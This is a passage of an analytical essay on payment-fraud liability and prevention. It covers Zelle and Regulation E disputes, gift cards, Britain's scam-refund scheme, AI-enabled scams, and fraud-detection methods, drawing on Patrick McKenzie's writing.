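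McKenzie thinks the regulation protects the customer anyway. On his reading, Congress foresaw that criminals would con people into misusing electronic payments and decided that banks should pay when that happened. He compares Susan's call to a skimmer, a device that thieves attach to a cash machine to copy cards. Banks refund skimming victims without arguing that they chose to put their card in. He accepts that someone who pays by Zelle for trainers that never arrive can't expect the purchase protection of a credit card, but he calls it "indefensible" to extend that reasoning to customers who have been defrauded.

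The banks reply that the customer authorised the payment, even if a criminal lied to obtain it. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit* (2026) summarises their argument that scammers persuade people by phone, text and social media, where the banks often can't see what is happening. Chase's terms, which McKenzie quotes, exclude refunds for authorised Zelle payments except under a limited programme for certain impostor scams. The terms also say the law doesn't require even those refunds.

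The CFPB guidance supports McKenzie on part of this. If Susan tricks the customer into reading out a login or a texted code and then sends the money herself, the transfer is unauthorised. The customer's carelessness makes no difference, and the bank can't use its terms to remove the right to a refund. But in each of the guidance's examples of fraud, someone other than the customer makes the transfer.

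The wording of Regulation E favours the banks when customers make the transfer themselves. McKenzie's skimmer is a weak comparison, because the thief makes the later withdrawal with the copied card, which easily fits the definition of an unauthorised transfer. A better comparison is a forced cash machine withdrawal, which the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* treats as unauthorised even though the customer makes it. But that exception covers force, and a court might conclude that the drafters would have mentioned persuasion if they had meant to include it.

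McKenzie's argument is stronger for a recent fraud in Chicago, where fake charity collectors asked passers-by to tap a card for a donation of perhaps $10 and charged them $4,000. Someone else entered that amount without the donors' agreement. Some banks still refused refunds, saying the victims had handed over their devices.

If the banks are right about Susan, a customer who is tricked into reading out a code gets his money back, but one who believes the same lie and follows her instructions on his own phone does not.

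Litigation over Zelle has not settled who pays when a customer is deceived. The CFPB sued Early Warning Services and three of its owner banks in late 2024, but dropped the case in March 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed her own suit that August (Fortune, 2025). That suit went to federal court and was sent back to state court in February 2026, according to Hill (2026) in *NY AG's Zelle Fraud Suit Sent Back To State Court*.

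On 20 July 2026, a state judge allowed most of James's case to proceed. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026), James says missing safety features let fraudsters steal more than $1 billion, and Zelle plans to appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York court refuses to dismiss attorney general's sweeping fraud case* (2026) notes that the judge had to assume the state's allegations were true and did not find that Early Warning Services broke the law.

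James relies on New York law, arguing that the company advertised Zelle as safe while knowing that criminals were exploiting it. Courts could decide her case without ruling on what Regulation E means. McKenzie wrote around New Year 2026 that one could easily imagine a patchwork of state actions replacing the federal regulator. New York's suit was already under way by then. Block, which owns the payment app Cash App, agreed to pay $45 million in another New York case a few weeks before the July ruling.

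### Gift cards

A victim who pays with gift cards is usually worse off than one who uses Zelle. In *The gift card accountability sink*, McKenzie imagines a caller pretending to be from the tax authorities. If the victim reads out a debit card number, the bank has a legal duty to act and a standard procedure for returning the money. If he reads out the number and PIN of a gift card, he will probably be told to file a police report, which is unlikely to recover anything.

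Most retailers hire a specialist firm called a programme manager, such as Blackhawk Network or InComm Payments, to run their gift cards and keep the records of each card's balance. The retailer can truthfully tell the victim that it sells and accepts the cards but does not issue them. Its fraud department may have no access to the records and no way to find out who spent the money. The programme manager has the records but owes the victim no refund, because gift cards are exempt from Regulation E's fraud protections. Both firms can do their jobs properly without either taking responsibility for the loss.

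The rules on identity checks are also looser for store gift cards. McKenzie says FinCEN exempts shops that sell cards worth less than $2,000 each, unless they sell one person more than $10,000 of cards in a day. A customer who buys twenty-one $500 cards in a day passes that threshold by spending $10,500. If he splits the purchase into three transactions, the shop may never notice, because it has had little reason to build a system that recognises him. Fraudsters learn which shops lack such systems and send their victims there.

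McKenzie doesn't think the exemption is foolish. Gift cards let people without bank accounts buy things online, and retailers told the government that identity checks on small purchases would be a heavy burden. He regards the fraud as a tradeoff in a mostly well-intentioned policy. But the fraud victims had no part in making that tradeoff, and neither the retailer nor the programme manager loses much if the fraud grows.

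### Refunds by law in Britain

Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund eligible victims of authorised payment scams. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half of the refund, according to PSR (2026), a report by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. The receiving firm therefore has a reason to look for money mules among its own customers.

The scheme's maximum refund is £85,000, and firms may deduct up to £100 unless the victim is vulnerable. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the regulator had planned a maximum of £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency.

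Within those limits, the PSR reports that victims recovered 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) summarises an independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The review found that losses to these scams over Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and that the share of all losses that victims recovered rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR adds that firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, as one would expect if the threat of paying refunds changed their behaviour. However, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the refund rule was not the only reason firms had tightened their controls.

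UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disagrees that the policy is stopping fraud. It says authorised payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further rise of 22% in the first half of 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with Frontier's, because Frontier compared the policy's first year with part of 2023, while UK Finance compared 2025 with 2024 and probably counted some payments that the scheme excludes. Both could be right if criminals have moved to the excluded payments, or if the early benefit has faded.

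American banks warn that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The PSR sees no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious, and notes that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The 3% figure is weak evidence because it measures how often banks could justify a refusal, and customers may have become a little more careless without giving banks grounds to refuse. But the objection hardly applies to Susan's victim, who thinks he is protecting his money and isn't counting on a refund. It applies more to a buyer tempted by a suspiciously cheap pair of trainers.

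A different risk is that criminals will pose as victims. A Zelle spokesperson said James's lawsuit would give them "a blueprint for guaranteed payouts". The British refund figures can't rule this out, because a successful false claim would look like any other refund.

Refunds may also slow payments. A bank that has to pay for scams will question or hold more transfers, and many of those will be honest, so the argument about the optimal amount of fraud applies here too. The PSR's published results don't count these delays. McKenzie acknowledges that customers resent such questions and that scammers coach their victims to answer them, but he thinks instant, irreversible payment increases the risk of fraud. Some delay may be worthwhile, because someone who used an older type of bank transfer and has doubts the next morning may still have time to recover the money.

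The American banks also predict that smaller institutions would leave Zelle or start charging fees. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the British review found no evidence of firms leaving the market. Britain caps reimbursement at £85,000, which may have helped keep firms in the market. McKenzie's reading of Regulation E includes no such cap on what a US bank could owe.

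### When AI does the persuading

American banks usually pay for thefts made with stolen passwords, so they have good reason to prevent them. They have less reason to protect customers who are tricked into sending the money themselves. As generative AI makes deception easier, criminals will have more reason to trick customers this way, and a larger share of losses will fall on people with no right to a refund.

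British losses have recently shifted from unauthorised fraud towards authorised payment fraud. According to Business Quarter, authorised payment fraud rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2% in value and 17% in number of cases. AI may have contributed, but better protection of passwords and cards would produce the same pattern.

McKenzie's reading of Regulation E would give US banks a stronger incentive to stop these scams without a new law. But it would make the victim's bank pay, not the bank that opened the criminals' account. The banks would need to agree on a way to share losses, as card companies did long ago and as British firms now must.

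Liability is harder to settle when customers let AI agents make payments. Under the Federal Reserve commentary, a customer who gives someone, such as a relative, access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If the same rule applied to software, the customer would pay for an agent's mistakes. But if a fraudulent website tricked the agent into paying a criminal, the bank could argue that the customer had authorised the agent, while the customer could argue that the criminal had gained control of the account by fraud.

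The 2010 commentary was written with people in mind. Britain's financial regulator is planning rules on AI agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them and who is accountable for what they do, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). McKenzie is not known to have said who should pay when a scammer deceives an AI agent instead of its owner.

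## How McKenzie would detect and prevent fraud

McKenzie thinks most fraud is easier to find than its victims assume. He wrote his 2026 essay on fraud investigation partly for officials and journalists, who he believes keep relearning what banks and payment companies already know. The essay's methods rely on fraud businesses sharing suppliers and tending to repeat what has worked.

### Looking for the business

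The cheapest method is to check what known fraudsters are doing now. McKenzie borrows Dan Davies's observation that people who have committed fraud usually go on to commit another. Banks and card networks keep blacklists for this reason, while government programmes tend to treat every applicant as if they had no history. He wants officials to record who is behind each company. They could start by reading public company filings, since many of the people convicted of fraud in Minnesota had run their companies in their own names, sometimes several in succession.

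An investigator can also map which companies use the same mail services, accountants and banks. Suppose a new company's first four customers all used to be customers of a company that turned out to be fraudulent. The customers may have sold their identities, or somebody may have stolen the old company's client list. McKenzie thinks this justifies a closer look at the new company but proves nothing against the customers. He would also count fraud cases by bank, because fraudsters learn which banks ask the fewest questions.

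A shared address is weak evidence of fraud by itself. Many technology startups list 548 Market Street in San Francisco as their address because a mail-handling company operates there, and the same company handles mail for McKenzie's newsletter. An investigator has to know which suppliers have few honest customers.

Another method is to sort new accounts by growth rate. A fraud has to keep growing to cover its earlier lies, and the growth it reports is often absurd. Feeding Our Future, which claimed public money for meals in Minnesota, grew by 578% a year for two years, to about 46 times its original size. Uber averaged 226% a year during its fastest expansion, which would multiply a business by about 11 over two years.

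The comparison is a little unfair, because a small organisation can multiply its income more easily than a large one. McKenzie also concedes that growth of 1,000% a year is barely impressive in AI software. An investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but many of the organisations near the top will be honest.

His last method is to check the peripheral details of a story, because fraudsters prepare the documents they expect someone to inspect and neglect the rest. If parents at a childcare centre supposedly work for a cleaning company, an investigator can ring the company and ask for a quote. If whoever answers is baffled by the request, the company probably isn't a real cleaning business.

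### An afternoon's work

Mapping a fraud network used to require expensive software and consultants, and a government agency could wait years for a contract. McKenzie says an investigator with no technical training could now have an LLM group internet addresses during a lunch break, for less than the price of the lunch. He calls this an "emerging defender's advantage". He says that for government the analysis is now "an afternoon's work, if we allow ourselves to do it".

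He was less optimistic on Complex Systems later that year. He said LLMs were good news for attackers and might also help defenders, but the help for defenders would "take longer to bake".

The two remarks are compatible if the first is about the cost of analysis and the second is about how soon anyone will use it. A criminal can try a new tool the day it comes out and loses little if it fails, but an investigator needs records that several agencies may hold, permission to combine them, and time to check each match before stopping anyone's payments.

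McKenzie gives no example of an LLM exposing a fraud ring. His claim is still plausible, because grouping records by shared details is routine for current models. Criminals could respond by using separate addresses, banks and accountants for each company, but they would lose the savings from sharing them. The larger obstacle is that an agency may lack access to the data, however little the analysis costs.

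### Behaviour instead of forms

McKenzie trusts machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases, more than application forms, because applicants control what they write and know that someone will read it. Only the defender sees how thousands of honest customers behave, including their typing errors and odd habits, so fraudsters can't copy that behavior. When Covid arrived, revenue rose at both real supermarkets and frauds, but the frauds had no supermarket operations behind the increase. As investigators identify more frauds, the model has more examples to learn from.

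The older approach is to write fixed rules. In *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*, McKenzie recalls an attack on his own small software business by card testers, who make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. They all used Hotmail addresses with six random digits before the @ sign. He had sold about 8,000 copies of his software, none to an address like that, so he wrote a rule to catch them. He gave away the software on suspicious orders and displayed the usual success message instead of refusing them. The testers could no longer tell good cards from bad ones, and soon left him alone.

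That rule worked because the attackers were careless and he knew his customers. But attackers learn to avoid fixed rules, and some rules that sound sensible are bad from the start. Many businesses want to block cards used outside the country where they were issued, which would block McKenzie, who splits his time between Japan and the United States.

Stripe's results support his preference for behavioural data. When a card is new to a business that uses Stripe, there is a 92% chance that Stripe has already seen it elsewhere. Emily Sands, who leads Stripe's data and machine-learning work, told McKenzie that card testing on Stripe had fallen by 80% in two years while rising across the internet. Stripe has since reported that a model trained on tens of billions of transactions raised its detection of these attacks on large businesses by 64%. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments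 Foundation Model*, the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%.

These are Stripe's own figures for a product it sells, and McKenzie advises Stripe. Stripe can also count only the attacks it eventually recognises. Still, the improvement is large, and machine learning should do well at detecting card testing because it involves huge numbers of similar payments. A customer deceived by someone pretending to call from his bank makes one payment, from his usual phone, with his own password. Stripe's results are not evidence that a model could detect this kind of fraud.

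Even an accurate fraud system blocks many honest people. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and the system would block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. Sands says that over half of US cardholders have a legitimate payment declined in a given year, though banks cause many of those refusals.

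Better data can reduce both kinds of mistake. Sands reports that over the past year Stripe's customers saw 20% fewer requests to prove their identity and 8% less fraud. McKenzie hopes for similar gains in public benefits, where agencies could give most applicants a shorter form and look closely only at suspicious cases. I expect smaller gains there, because a childcare programme has far fewer transactions and confirmed frauds to learn from than a payments company.

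### Stopping the money before it leaves

Minnesota's childcare subsidies show how hard it is to prove fraud when a programme pays first and checks later. The main evidence that a child had attended a centre was a handwritten sign-in sheet. Prosecutors called the sheets "almost comical" and "useless", according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Child Care Assistance Program* (2019). To disprove them, investigators had to film the doors for weeks, count the children and compare the totals with the bills. Over 12 days, one centre billed for 837 children, but the cameras recorded 546. In another case, prosecutors had to drop the charges because someone had lost the recording.

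McKenzie objects that the state started paying businesses on almost worthless evidence but needed excellent evidence to stop. He would require more proof from businesses at the start and let officials cut them off on weaker evidence. When the auditor asked the state's investigators for solutions, they similarly called for tighter licensing and billing controls instead of more investigators.

McKenzie overstates how much is known about the scale of the fraud. He correctly reports that state investigators believed more than half of the payments to childcare centres were fraudulent, but then compares the programme to a pond "known to have 50% blue fish". The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor believed the fraud exceeded the $5 million to $6 million that prosecutors had proved, but wrote that it "cannot offer a reliable estimate of how much fraud exists in the program".

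The 50% figure came from the manager of the investigations unit. He counted all the money paid to about 100 suspect centres, including payments for children who attended but received very poor care. The department's inspector general told legislators she did not trust the figure, and the investigators disagreed when the auditor interviewed them separately. The sign-in sheets were a bad control whatever the true share was.

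McKenzie's best evidence for checking before paying is the research on ambulance rides to dialysis. In *Ambulance Taxis*, Eliason, League and colleagues (2025) studied these rides, on which Medicare spent $7.7 billion between 2003 and 2017. Medicare covers them only for patients who cannot travel safely any other way, but many companies were driving patients who could. In December 2014 Medicare began requiring companies in three states to prove a patient's need before it would pay for regular rides. It extended this rule, known as prior authorisation, to five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016. Meanwhile, prosecutors brought cases in different districts at different times.

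The staggered timing let the researchers compare districts that had a change with districts that did not, over the two years before and after each change. They adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for nationwide changes from month to month. Prior authorisation cut payments by 68%. After the first criminal case in a district, payments fell by 19% and rides by 24%, although the evidence for the fall in payments is statistically weak. Civil lawsuits had no measurable effect.

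Patients did not seem to suffer. The researchers found no increase in deaths or hospital stays, and could rule out a drop of 0.6% or more in dialysis sessions. Medicare's chief actuary expected a nationwide program to cost about $29 million a year after the first year, but the pilot saved more than $300 million in its first two years.

The explanation is that the firms stood to lose little. Eliason and colleagues estimate that only 2.4% of the firms that may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014 faced criminal charges. The firms that were taken to court had received about $5.4 million each. Given the low chance of a lawsuit and the amount the government recovered, a firm could expect to lose about $72,000. Ignoring the risk of prison, fraud was profitable for any firm with a profit margin above 1.4%. Prior authorisation worked because it removed most of the revenue.

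McKenzie slightly overstates the findings. He says prosecutions reduced "fraudulent behavior" by about 20%, but the study measured all payments, including honest ones. He calls the 68% fall "permanent", but the estimate covers two years. The study also doesn't show that Medicare could do without prosecutions, because prior authorisation supplemented the existing criminal law.

The result also partly conflicts with his distrust of forms, since prior authorisation is a form. Unlike a sign-in sheet, it needs a doctor's signature, and a trained reviewer reads it before Medicare pays. Medicare turned down 65% of requests in 2015. Generative AI has since made medical paperwork easier to forge, so a reviewer today may need to confirm the request with the doctor.

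### The phone call and the workspace video

In 2022 McKenzie suggested that shops ask buyers who place risky orders to enter a code sent to their phone or speak to someone in the fraud department. He wrote that phone numbers and voice calls were expensive compared with synthetic identities and tended to reveal information about the operation behind them. A gang with a thousand invented customers would need a thousand phone numbers and enough people to talk convincingly on all of them.

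Voice agents, AI systems that hold spoken conversations, remove most of the labour. McKenzie now says that a generic voice costs pennies. One system could answer for every invented customer, at any hour, with the right personal details, so a convincing conversation is no longer much evidence that the customer is real.

The phone number is still useful. The gang has to get it from somewhere, and a company that sees the same number or device behind several accounts can link those accounts, however good the voice is. Defenders can also use voice agents to call far more customers than their staff could, but these calls annoy the honest ones.

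McKenzie told a team of fraud analysts, who couldn't understand every industry, to ask businesses for a quick phone video of their workspace. A real machine shop can easily film its machines, and an analyst needs only a minute to watch the video. McKenzie accepted that someone could fake one, but it might take them a week, and a fraudster already tracking dozens of invented companies in a spreadsheet would struggle to do it for all of them.

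Both of those difficulties have shrunk. An LLM can keep dozens of false stories consistent, and making a video no longer takes a week. In a demonstration described in *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026), Gordon Sheppard, head of fraud operations at the tax company H&R Block, used one photograph, a 30-second audio clip and about 20 minutes of work to make a convincing video of himself speaking Mandarin, Italian and Russian. McKenzie's estimate that imitating a voice takes thirty minutes of recordings therefore seems to be out of date already.

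The demonstration showed a talking face rather than a tour of a machine shop, so it doesn't prove that the workspace video is useless. An analyst could make the video harder to fake by asking, on a live call, for the serial number of a particular machine and then checking it with the manufacturer. But the check would then rely mostly on the manufacturer's record. Sheppard's example was a forged driving licence that was perfect except for its expiry date, which didn't match the official record. McKenzie's advice to check the edges of a story has held up better than his video check, because a fraudster can generate any picture but cannot easily change records that someone else keeps.

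### Suspicion by association

McKenzie tells investigators to expect fraud rings to cluster in ethnic communities. Most small firms hire people they already know, and conspirators have more reason to, because they need colleagues who will stay loyal under threat of prison. He argues that officials who ignore these frauds for fear of seeming prejudiced also abandon victims, since fraudsters often prey on their own community.

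The same facts make his network maps risky. Honest businesses in a close community also share accountants, banks and addresses, so a map that starts from one fraudulent firm will lead to its honest neighbours. McKenzie notes that postal codes predict a great deal, but US financial companies may not use them in their decisions because lenders there have a history of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. He says a list of banks with weak controls is not simply a list of banks that serve disadvantaged people. He may be right, but the lists are private and he gives no figures.

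This matters more when a match can cost someone a bank account, which can close a business, than when it only leads to a request for a short video. McKenzie also suggests that investigators protect a useful signal by using it only to choose whom to investigate, then building the case from ordinary records. He advises them to ask a lawyer first. A defendant might never learn why the agency picked him, and so could not challenge a biased method. An agency could at least record how often its closer checks find nothing, and whether that happens more often to some groups than to others.

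### Advice to individuals, and its limits

On Complex Systems, McKenzie advised individuals to trust only communication they start themselves, using a well-known number or address. If the bank calls, the customer should hang up and dial the number on the back of the card. Searching for the number is risky because criminals buy adverts under banks' names. The customer can ask for the caller's extension and "desk name", an alias that bank staff use for their own safety, and the bank should be able to reconnect them.

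He also advises people to tell their relatives that they will never call urgently about money. A relative who gets such a call, or one about somebody's safety, should call the police. He says the police will probably do nothing, which is usually the right response to a fake kidnapping. Goregaokar suggests a family password. For an unusual payment, he recommends a video call in which one person mentions something the two have never discussed online.

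These rules work against impersonation however good the fake is, because they don't depend on recognising a voice. They protect much less against romance-baiting, in which the criminal invents a person instead of imitating someone the victim could call.

McKenzie doesn't expect individual caution to solve the problem, partly because real institutions behave much like scammers. When he bought a house, he was warned not to trust emails about the payment. He called the title company, which handles the transfer of ownership, and it emailed him a link. He also dislikes the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff, because he thinks a system that lets one mistaken click do serious damage needs fixing. He believes that attacking the criminals' business model and changing how money moves have achieved more than blaming users, which has achieved little.

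He therefore wants intervention at several points where a scam can be stopped. Banks are one, but they can't block all payments to new recipients, because people pay new recipients all the time. He also wants telephone companies to stop probable scam calls before the phone rings, much as email providers already filter junk mail. Goregaokar says newer standards make it easier to detect a false caller ID.

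McKenzie thinks email providers still mainly catch the scams of ten years ago, and expects an LLM in the inbox to intercept newer ones before the user sees them. Such a filter would have to read private correspondence, and it would sometimes hide a real job offer or a bank's genuine warning.

McKenzie also names the AI laboratories, but doesn't specify what they should do. They could stop their models from imitating real people's voices and close accounts used for scams. But filters can miss romance-baiting, and criminals can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Banks and telephone companies are better placed to intervene, because a criminal who runs his own model still needs a phone number to call from and an account to receive the money.
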